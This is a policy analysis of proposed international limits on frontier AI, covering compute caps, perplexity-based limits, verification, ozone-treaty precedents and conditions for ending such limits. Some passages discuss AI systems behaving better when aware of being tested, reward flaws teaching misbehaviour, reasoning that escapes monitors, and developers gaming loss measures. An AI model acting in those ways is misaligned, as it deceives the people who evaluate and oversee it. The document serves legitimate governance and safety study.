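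### A duty to stay away from an unknown line

Like the book's version, the draft bans both superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent accidental creation as well as deliberate creation. They contrast this with the ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers only weapons designed to blind people.

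Defining a material advance is difficult, because a more efficient chip, a better training method and a well-written textbook could all bring superintelligence closer. The numerical caps cover some cases, and the agency would have to decide the rest one by one. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study. A state that signed would therefore be agreeing to a procedure for setting limits at least as much as to the limits themselves.

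### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the cap could reach a level of capability that would have taken 27 (3³) times as much compute when the cap was set.

The threefold figure for annual efficiency gains is probably too low now, since METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, the annual gain would be 3², or ninefold, with a range of about 4 to 27. This is a rough estimate, because METR measured capability at one company, while the threefold figure comes from older data on the whole field.

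| Annual gain in efficiency | Cap permits after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the 2024 estimate) | 3 times as much | 9 times | 27 times |
| 4.2 times (low end) | 4.2 times | 17 times | 73 times |
| 9 times (central estimate) | 9 times | 81 times | 729 times |
| 27 times (high end) | 27 times | 729 times | 20,000 times |

If training efficiency improves ninefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three years' time would match one of about 7 × 10²⁶ today, roughly the size of the largest runs so far. A cap of 10²⁴ operations, well below today's frontier, would by then allow models roughly as capable as today's frontier models.

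Compute thresholds in existing laws can miss frontier models. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models face special safety rules. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, and since June it has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

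An agency could keep lowering the cap to offset gains in training efficiency. The MIRI draft lets the agency's director-general do so at once if waiting would be a security risk, but after 30 days both the United States and China must agree. To stay equally strict for three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² if efficiency tripled each year, or 1.4 × 10²¹ if it rose ninefold each year. Sixteen H100s could complete a training run of that last size in about a day, so enforcing the cap would mean policing clusters too small to find reliably.

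### Restricting research to protect the cap

This erosion is why the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled, which states could allow under monitoring, or as prohibited. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

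Steady progress is easier to manage than a sudden jump. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the historical rate. If a laboratory made a similar discovery in secret, the agency wouldn't know to lower the cap.

Verifying a research ban means keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and be stationed inside the riskiest organisations. This might detect a large programme run by well-known researchers, but probably not a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede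 that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is necessary here.

### Triggers based on capability

The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 uses compute only to select models for close oversight. Developers of models above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

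A developer that crosses the threshold faces an audit rather than a ban, so the drafters can set the threshold low without stopping harmless projects. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have been too high, because it would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, however dangerous an audit might have found them. The institutes would also have to define "unacceptable" under pressure, while assessing a particular company's model.

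Another drawback of capability triggers is that a model must exist before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, states need to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. That would be far more intrusive, and it might fail if someone had already copied the weights.

A treaty can set the trigger for its limits at a precursor capability, an easier ability that a model would need before it could have the dangerous one. For example, an agent would need to be able to navigate an unfamiliar computer network and pursue a goal for a long time before it could attack a power grid without help. If an agent clearly can't do these things, testers can be fairly confident that it can't carry out the attack.

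The method works only if the precursor is necessary. A model that can't write its own software exploit might buy one from a criminal. The precursor must also appear early enough. Suppose it usually appears eight months before the danger, and states need three months to test for it and four to bring limits into effect, which leaves one month to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the precursor appears four months before the danger and the limits arrive three months late.

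Harmless models also have precursors. The ability to work towards a goal for days would help an attacker, but customers also want it in an office assistant. A treaty that banned every model with such an ability would prohibit much useful AI, so a precursor is a better trigger for closer testing than for a ban.

### Perplexity as a general measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities will matter. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

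A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower figures are better. Developers take the measurement after pre-training, on text the model hasn't seen.

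Pachocki argues that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. Perplexity summarizes broad progress in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and is available before the later stages of training begin. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

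Under the proposal, developers wouldn't cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

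States can use perplexity to detect general progress, but not to determine where the danger begins. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A loss limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about the danger, just as a compute cap of 10²⁴ operations is. Unlike the compute cap, though, it wouldn't weaken as developers learned to reach the same loss with less compute.

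The figures also aren't comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.83 and 0.63. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could quite easily prepare a shared set of texts.

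### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published loss figures for the company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using figures reported by 机器之心. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

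| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit that barred OpenAI's models from going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that gap is about ten months of progress. Pachocki acknowledged that the measure doesn't count advances outside pre-training, which is presumably why the proposal also mentions other measurements. But these figures make it hard to defend perplexity as the main limit. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. In November METR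 found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much.

Another drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its product. It might change how it finishes pre-training, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token, and recover the lost performance later. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't notice. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler changes might be hard to distinguish from honest research. By contrast, a developer that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about the results.

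Kaplan's last objection is that the limit might make AI less safe, because laboratories would take weaker base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence for the objection, because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors.

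However, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems used for monitoring to improve as well. It is therefore unclear whether a limit on pre-training would help or harm safety, and neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company is neutral on the question, since the limit would bind both.

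Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity isn't enough, because they think post-training alone may be able to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and establish a standard that developers could improve. They worry more that laboratories would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If the limit then lapsed, or one company broke it, two years of unused gains at threefold a year could be applied at once, with the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute.

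### Who takes the measurement

Most of these numbers come from the companies the limits would bind. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October assessment, it said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell how much is missing.

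Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. This access would include unreleased models, which matter most if they speed up research. An international agreement would have to make the access compulsory and settle what the evaluators may tell foreign governments.

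Government institutes could take the measurements instead, but their results would have to agree. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one of Meta's open-weight models and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. A treaty would therefore have to specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts as well as the passing score.

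Institutes that use identical methods can still get different results. Suppose two institutes each give a model 50 tasks, and it has an even chance of success on every one. Their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more over a third of the time. If the treaty's limit were 50%, one institute could easily report a violation while the other cleared the model. Larger tests would help, as would a rule agreed in advance for combining the results.

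Rival states also have to check each other without giving away secrets. Compute is the easiest proxy to check this way, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without seeing a model's weights. The MIRI draft goes much further by requiring developers to show their training code and data to American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors are not allowed to take storage devices away, but a good training method may be short enough to remember.

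Measuring a model's loss could in principle reveal less to inspectors than examining its training process. Inspectors could bring secret text to the developer's site, have the model predict it on an isolated machine, and leave with a single number. But they would also need to know that the developer hadn't substituted a weaker model or deliberately made the model predict worse, which might require examining the training process anyway. Capability tests are even harder to share, because a successful hacking test shows a rival what the model can do and how it did it. These problems favour an agreement between the United States and China that sets compute limits each side can verify and leaves detailed capability testing to each country's own institute.

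### Setting the limit too low or too high

Scher and colleagues choose low limits on training compute because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model, and they think exceeding that amount would do enormous harm. An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose each tenfold increase in the compute cap brings 10 units of benefit. If there is a danger threshold, it is equally likely to fall in any of the four tenfold steps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, and crossing it does 1,000 units of harm.

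Someone certain that the line exists sees a 25% chance of crossing it at the first step. The expected loss is 250 units for a gain of 10, so they will want the lowest cap. Someone who sees only a 2% chance that the line exists expects to lose 5 units for the same gain and will want to raise the cap. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance that the line exists is 4%, so doubt about where the line is doesn't justify the lowest cap by itself.

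A low limit also has practical drawbacks. It affects more companies, gives them more reason to cheat or lobby for withdrawal, and requires inspectors to look for smaller clusters. States can later agree to raise the limit, but they may be unable to undo the training of a dangerous model. Even so, if nobody can enforce the limit, it may stop only honest developers.

A poor proxy can be wrong in both directions. For example, a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3. Changing the limit wouldn't have fixed both errors, because any limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5.

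The loss from a mistake also depends on what happens to a developer that crosses the limit. Suppose that, at each step in the example, an audit reduces the benefit by 1 unit and catches 90% of dangerous models. The person who sees a 2% chance that the line exists would accept the audit, since it prevents an expected loss of 4.5 units. The person who is certain of the line would still prefer a ban, because the models the audit missed would cause a loss of 25 units on average, more than the 10 units of benefit lost under a ban.

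## How limits are loosened or ended as knowledge grows

If governments limit AI because they are unsure what it can do, the case for the limits changes as they learn more. An agreement therefore needs to state the conditions under which its members will loosen or end the limits. Treaties rarely include such conditions, but the agreements on the ozone layer show how states can commit before they have proof and revise the terms as evidence comes in.

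### Commitment before proof

States adopted the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* when scientists suspected, but had not proved, that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning the ozone layer. Its most specific duties require the parties to study atmospheric chemistry, the effects of extra ultraviolet light on people and materials, and possible substitutes for harmful chemicals, and to share their data. An annex lists substances that scientists thought might affect ozone, including CFCs, carbon dioxide, methane and water, but does not rank them by priority.

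The parties to the Vienna Convention promised to control an activity "should it be found" that it had harmful effects or was likely to have them, but they did not define what would count as such a finding. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports that the lack of controls disappointed many people. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, considers the Convention the first agreement in principle to tackle a global environmental problem before anyone had proved it scientifically. Both judgements are fair, because the Convention restricted nothing but gave governments regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, which they could use when they wanted controls two years later.

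In September 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. It froze consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and scheduled cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the Protocol imposed substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers". He notes elsewhere that scientists proved CFCs were involved in the Antarctic ozone hole only in March 1988, six months after the signing.

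The Protocol also required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with the help of expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. They could then adopt further cuts by a two-thirds vote, if the countries in favour represented at least half of all consumption. The new limits would bind every party, including those that had voted against them, six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical took longer because it required a formal amendment.

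The 50% cut had its own relaxation clause, under which the cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the experts' assessments. This in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted looser limits, because countries with just over a third of consumption could keep the cut, and an inconclusive assessment would leave it in place.

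The evidence pointed towards tighter limits. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which the parties adopted that June, required further reductions and came into force in March 1991. An amendment agreed in London, published by UNEP, also changed the voting rule. Future adjustments would need separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries, instead of support from countries that accounted for half of consumption.

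### Why AI is a harder case

The first adjusted limits came into force almost three and a half years after governments signed the Protocol. If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it would grow 60-fold to 3,000-fold in that time. It would grow 2.3-fold to 5-fold even between the adoption of the adjusted limits in June 1990 and their entry into force the following March. An effective agreement would slow this growth in member countries, but not in countries that hadn't joined. Expert panels that report every four years would be much too slow for AI.

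The dangers of AI are also harder to study than ozone depletion was. Scientists could measure the ozone layer without building more CFC factories, but the most direct way to learn what a more capable AI would do is to build it. A limit on AI therefore restricts some of the research that might justify lifting it.

Dialogue Earth argues that once manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, the case for action on ozone rested less on the science and more on economic benefits. The parties to the ozone agreements also kept tightening the limits, so the agreements are not an example of states agreeing that a danger has passed.

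### How other treaties end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for such experience in nine arms-control and environmental treaties, including the two on ozone. None specifies a result that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with states that want to leave before then.

| Treaty | Duration | How a state can leave | What happened |
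|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many other parties don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
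| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | No state has left |
| New START, on nuclear arms (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has expired |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | No end date | One year's notice, after four years | No state has left |
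| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after three years | The United States has given notice twice |

Some arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. Such a clause makes a government explain why it is leaving but does little to stop it.

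If an agreement had no exit clause, the parties could still end it if they all consented, under the general law of treaties, which states codified in 1969. A single state usually couldn't leave unless the parties had meant to allow it or circumstances had changed fundamentally in a way they hadn't foreseen. Finke thinks such a change might occur if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

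### Grading the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing limits by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only once the members have dealt with the risks of more advanced AI, even if companies try to meet its wording but not its purpose. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty a condition leaves to states whose assessment of AI changes, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

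| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
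| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The current American government does not, and Finke expects less worried governments to care more about the other three criteria. They might well prefer a fixed time limit, which has good precedent and is easy to verify but would expire whether or not AI had become safer.

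Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, lost jobs and other effects of AI. But it is hard to turn into something states can check. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model with special safeguards. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer then opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated every test case within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its relaxation condition, its members would have loosened the limits because of safeguards that the public could quickly defeat.

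The medium grade for the accuracy of "no AI incidents" seems too high. A good record under a limit is evidence about the models the limit allows, but not about the more capable ones that would follow. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a fall in the total might reflect better policing more than better control of AI. Someone could also deliberately cause an incident to keep the limit in place.

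### A five-year agreement

No single condition does well on every criterion, so Finke recommends a combination. The agreement would cap training compute for five years, while a new organisation drafted conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could leave at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

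The idea of settling the details later comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention, under which states began with research and postponed limits. Finke's AI agreement would instead set limits first and postpone the conditions for relaxing them, because AI changes too quickly for governments to leave it unrestricted while they study it. Experience under the cap might show which kinds of safety research the cap helps or hinders.

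Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outside country could plausibly catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

A notice period based on construction times will need revision if construction speeds up or the outsider can rent a finished data centre. A four-month notice period also helps a member that wants to race, since the others get so little warning. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires 12 months' notice. It would also make a departing state give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other states could still use force if the departing state then tried to build superintelligence. These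 terms would deter a casual exit, but they might also lead a government to refuse to join, or to cheat in secret instead of giving notice.

### If the parties never agree

Under Finke's recommendation, the limit lapses unless the parties agree either to the relaxation conditions or to an extension. A state that wants to end the limit can therefore refuse its consent in the fifth year, without having to cite extraordinary events or show that AI has become safer. It can also threaten a lapse to get weak conditions, and the more its partners fear an unrestricted race, the more they may concede.

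Unanimity would be hard to reach in a large group. Finke assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, 33 states in total. If each had a 98% chance of accepting a set of conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept is 0.98³³, or about 51%. At 95% each, it falls to 18%. Allies don't decide independently, so the true odds are probably better, but a single determined government could still block agreement. Finke suggests that the parties could let a smaller group decide. If only the United States and China decided, the chance at 98% each would rise to 96%, though each would then have a veto.

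The parties could instead keep the limit until they agreed to lift it. A state that wanted the limit to lapse could then no longer get its way by refusing to agree, but a state that benefited from the limit could, for example one that would lose an unrestricted race. The Montreal Protocol's rule for the 50% cut offers a compromise. An AI limit could continue after five years unless a large majority, including states with most of the world's AI chips, voted to end it. A dissatisfied state could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly and give its reasons. Under Finke's rule, it could let the agreement lapse and blame the others for the failure to agree.

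Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand. Research would continue under this compute cap, so ending the cap would release five years of unused efficiency gains at once, a 243-fold jump if efficiency improved threefold a year. Finke also envisages raising the cap gradually, which would avoid such a jump but requires the agreement that the parties in this case have failed to reach.

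### Consensus and public support

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift its restrictions once several things were in place:

- a research field that had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, meaning how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
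- an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they expect the halt might last decades.

These conditions appear in the explanation of the plan, but the draft's articles rely on votes. The United States and China would both have to agree to any amendment, and either could veto a higher compute cap. One government could therefore keep the limits after every condition had been met, or both could lift them before any had been met. Finke raises a related problem with the monitored project. If the condition requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep the limits in force by staying out.

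The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, sets less detailed conditions for ending a ban. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who feared that a ban would concentrate power, also objected to the exit condition. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Ball as saying that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had called for a permanent ban. The "until proven safe" part concerned him because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the clause was a compromise to win over people like Ball. Max Tegmark,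 who heads the institute, replied that people could rightly call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

Tegmark's answer is adequate for a public appeal, but a treaty needs the definitions. Ball's phrase "proven safe" sets a stricter standard than the Statement, which requires only broad consensus. It is unclear whether there would be a broad consensus if 80% of the relevant experts thought superintelligence could be built safely. The answer might depend on whether the experts came from AI companies, universities or safety organisations.

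Public support is easier to measure but harder to interpret. thezvi cites the institute's own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The poll shows support for imposing a ban, but not how much support governments should require before lifting it. A treaty would have to specify which countries to include, what question to ask and what majority to require, and allow for the money companies might spend on changing people's minds. Public support can't replace the scientific condition, because a popular system could still be dangerous.

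| | MIRI draft | Statement on Superintelligence | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Until both conditions are met | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who decides | The United States and China | Not specified | The parties together |
| If nobody agrees | The limits stay | The prohibition stays | The limits lapse |

### Permanent by accident, or over too soon

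A limit that its drafters meant to be temporary can become permanent because no available evidence could lift it. Suppose governments see a 10% chance that the next generation of AI would be dangerous, and will raise the cap once this falls below 1%. They run a series of independent tests that safe systems always pass. If a dangerous system would pass each test half the time, four passes are enough, because the remaining chance of danger is

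(0.1 × 0.5⁴) / (0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.7%.

If a dangerous system would pass each test 90% of the time, governments need 23 passes. If it would always pass, perhaps because it recognises the tests, no number of passes will lower the estimated chance that it is dangerous. Even with good tests, no number of passes would satisfy a treaty that demanded certainty. Drafters can guard against this by describing, before anyone signs, a set of results that would be enough to raise the cap by one step. If they can't describe any, they are proposing a permanent ban and should defend it as one.

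A limit with an end date can also fail by lapsing before anyone has learned enough to replace it. Suppose researchers have a 15% chance each year of developing a safety test that all the parties accept. The chance that they still have none is 44% after five years and 32% after seven. If the parties spend the first two years setting up the organisation and hiring its staff, the chance of having no test at the end of a five-year term rises to 61%. In that case, the parties would have accepted the drawbacks of delay but gained little of the knowledge that could have justified it.

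Raising the cap in small steps makes both failures less likely. A small step needs less evidence than removing the cap entirely, and the models it allows provide evidence for deciding on the next step. The method is safe only if the danger grows gradually enough for tests to detect it before a step goes too far.

### Research to pay for

To use any of these rules, governments need to know how often a dangerous system would pass their tests. Researchers can estimate this by training small models to have hidden dangerous tendencies and asking independent teams to find them. If the teams miss half of the models, governments can use 50% as the miss rate in their calculations. That rate may not hold for larger models, so the agreement would also have to fund studies of how it changes with model size.

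Such studies may eventually require a model above the cap. The MIRI draft lets its agency authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, under supervision and subject to an American or Chinese veto. Researchers could predict how a slightly larger model would behave, train it at a guarded site and compare the result with the prediction. This partly answers Ball's worry about research, but the coalition would be building a model it forbids everyone else to build. If the model proved dangerous, theft of its weights could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

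States also need results they can compare. The Vienna Convention stressed calibrating instruments against each other so that measurements from different countries would form a single record. An AI agreement could pay government institutes to run the same tests on the same models until they understood why their results differed. It could also fund research into safer kinds of AI, much as the Convention's parties agreed to cooperate in research on substitutes for harmful chemicals. One candidate is AI with mathematical guarantees about its behaviour, though Finke notes that many developers treat this as unachievable.

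Some of the work can begin without a treaty. Scher and colleagues want governments to fund safety research, tests of models before and after release, and pilot projects that use satellite data to check compliance. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks they see and the most promising ways to address them. The first survey would probably produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, but it could reveal where experts in the two countries agree.
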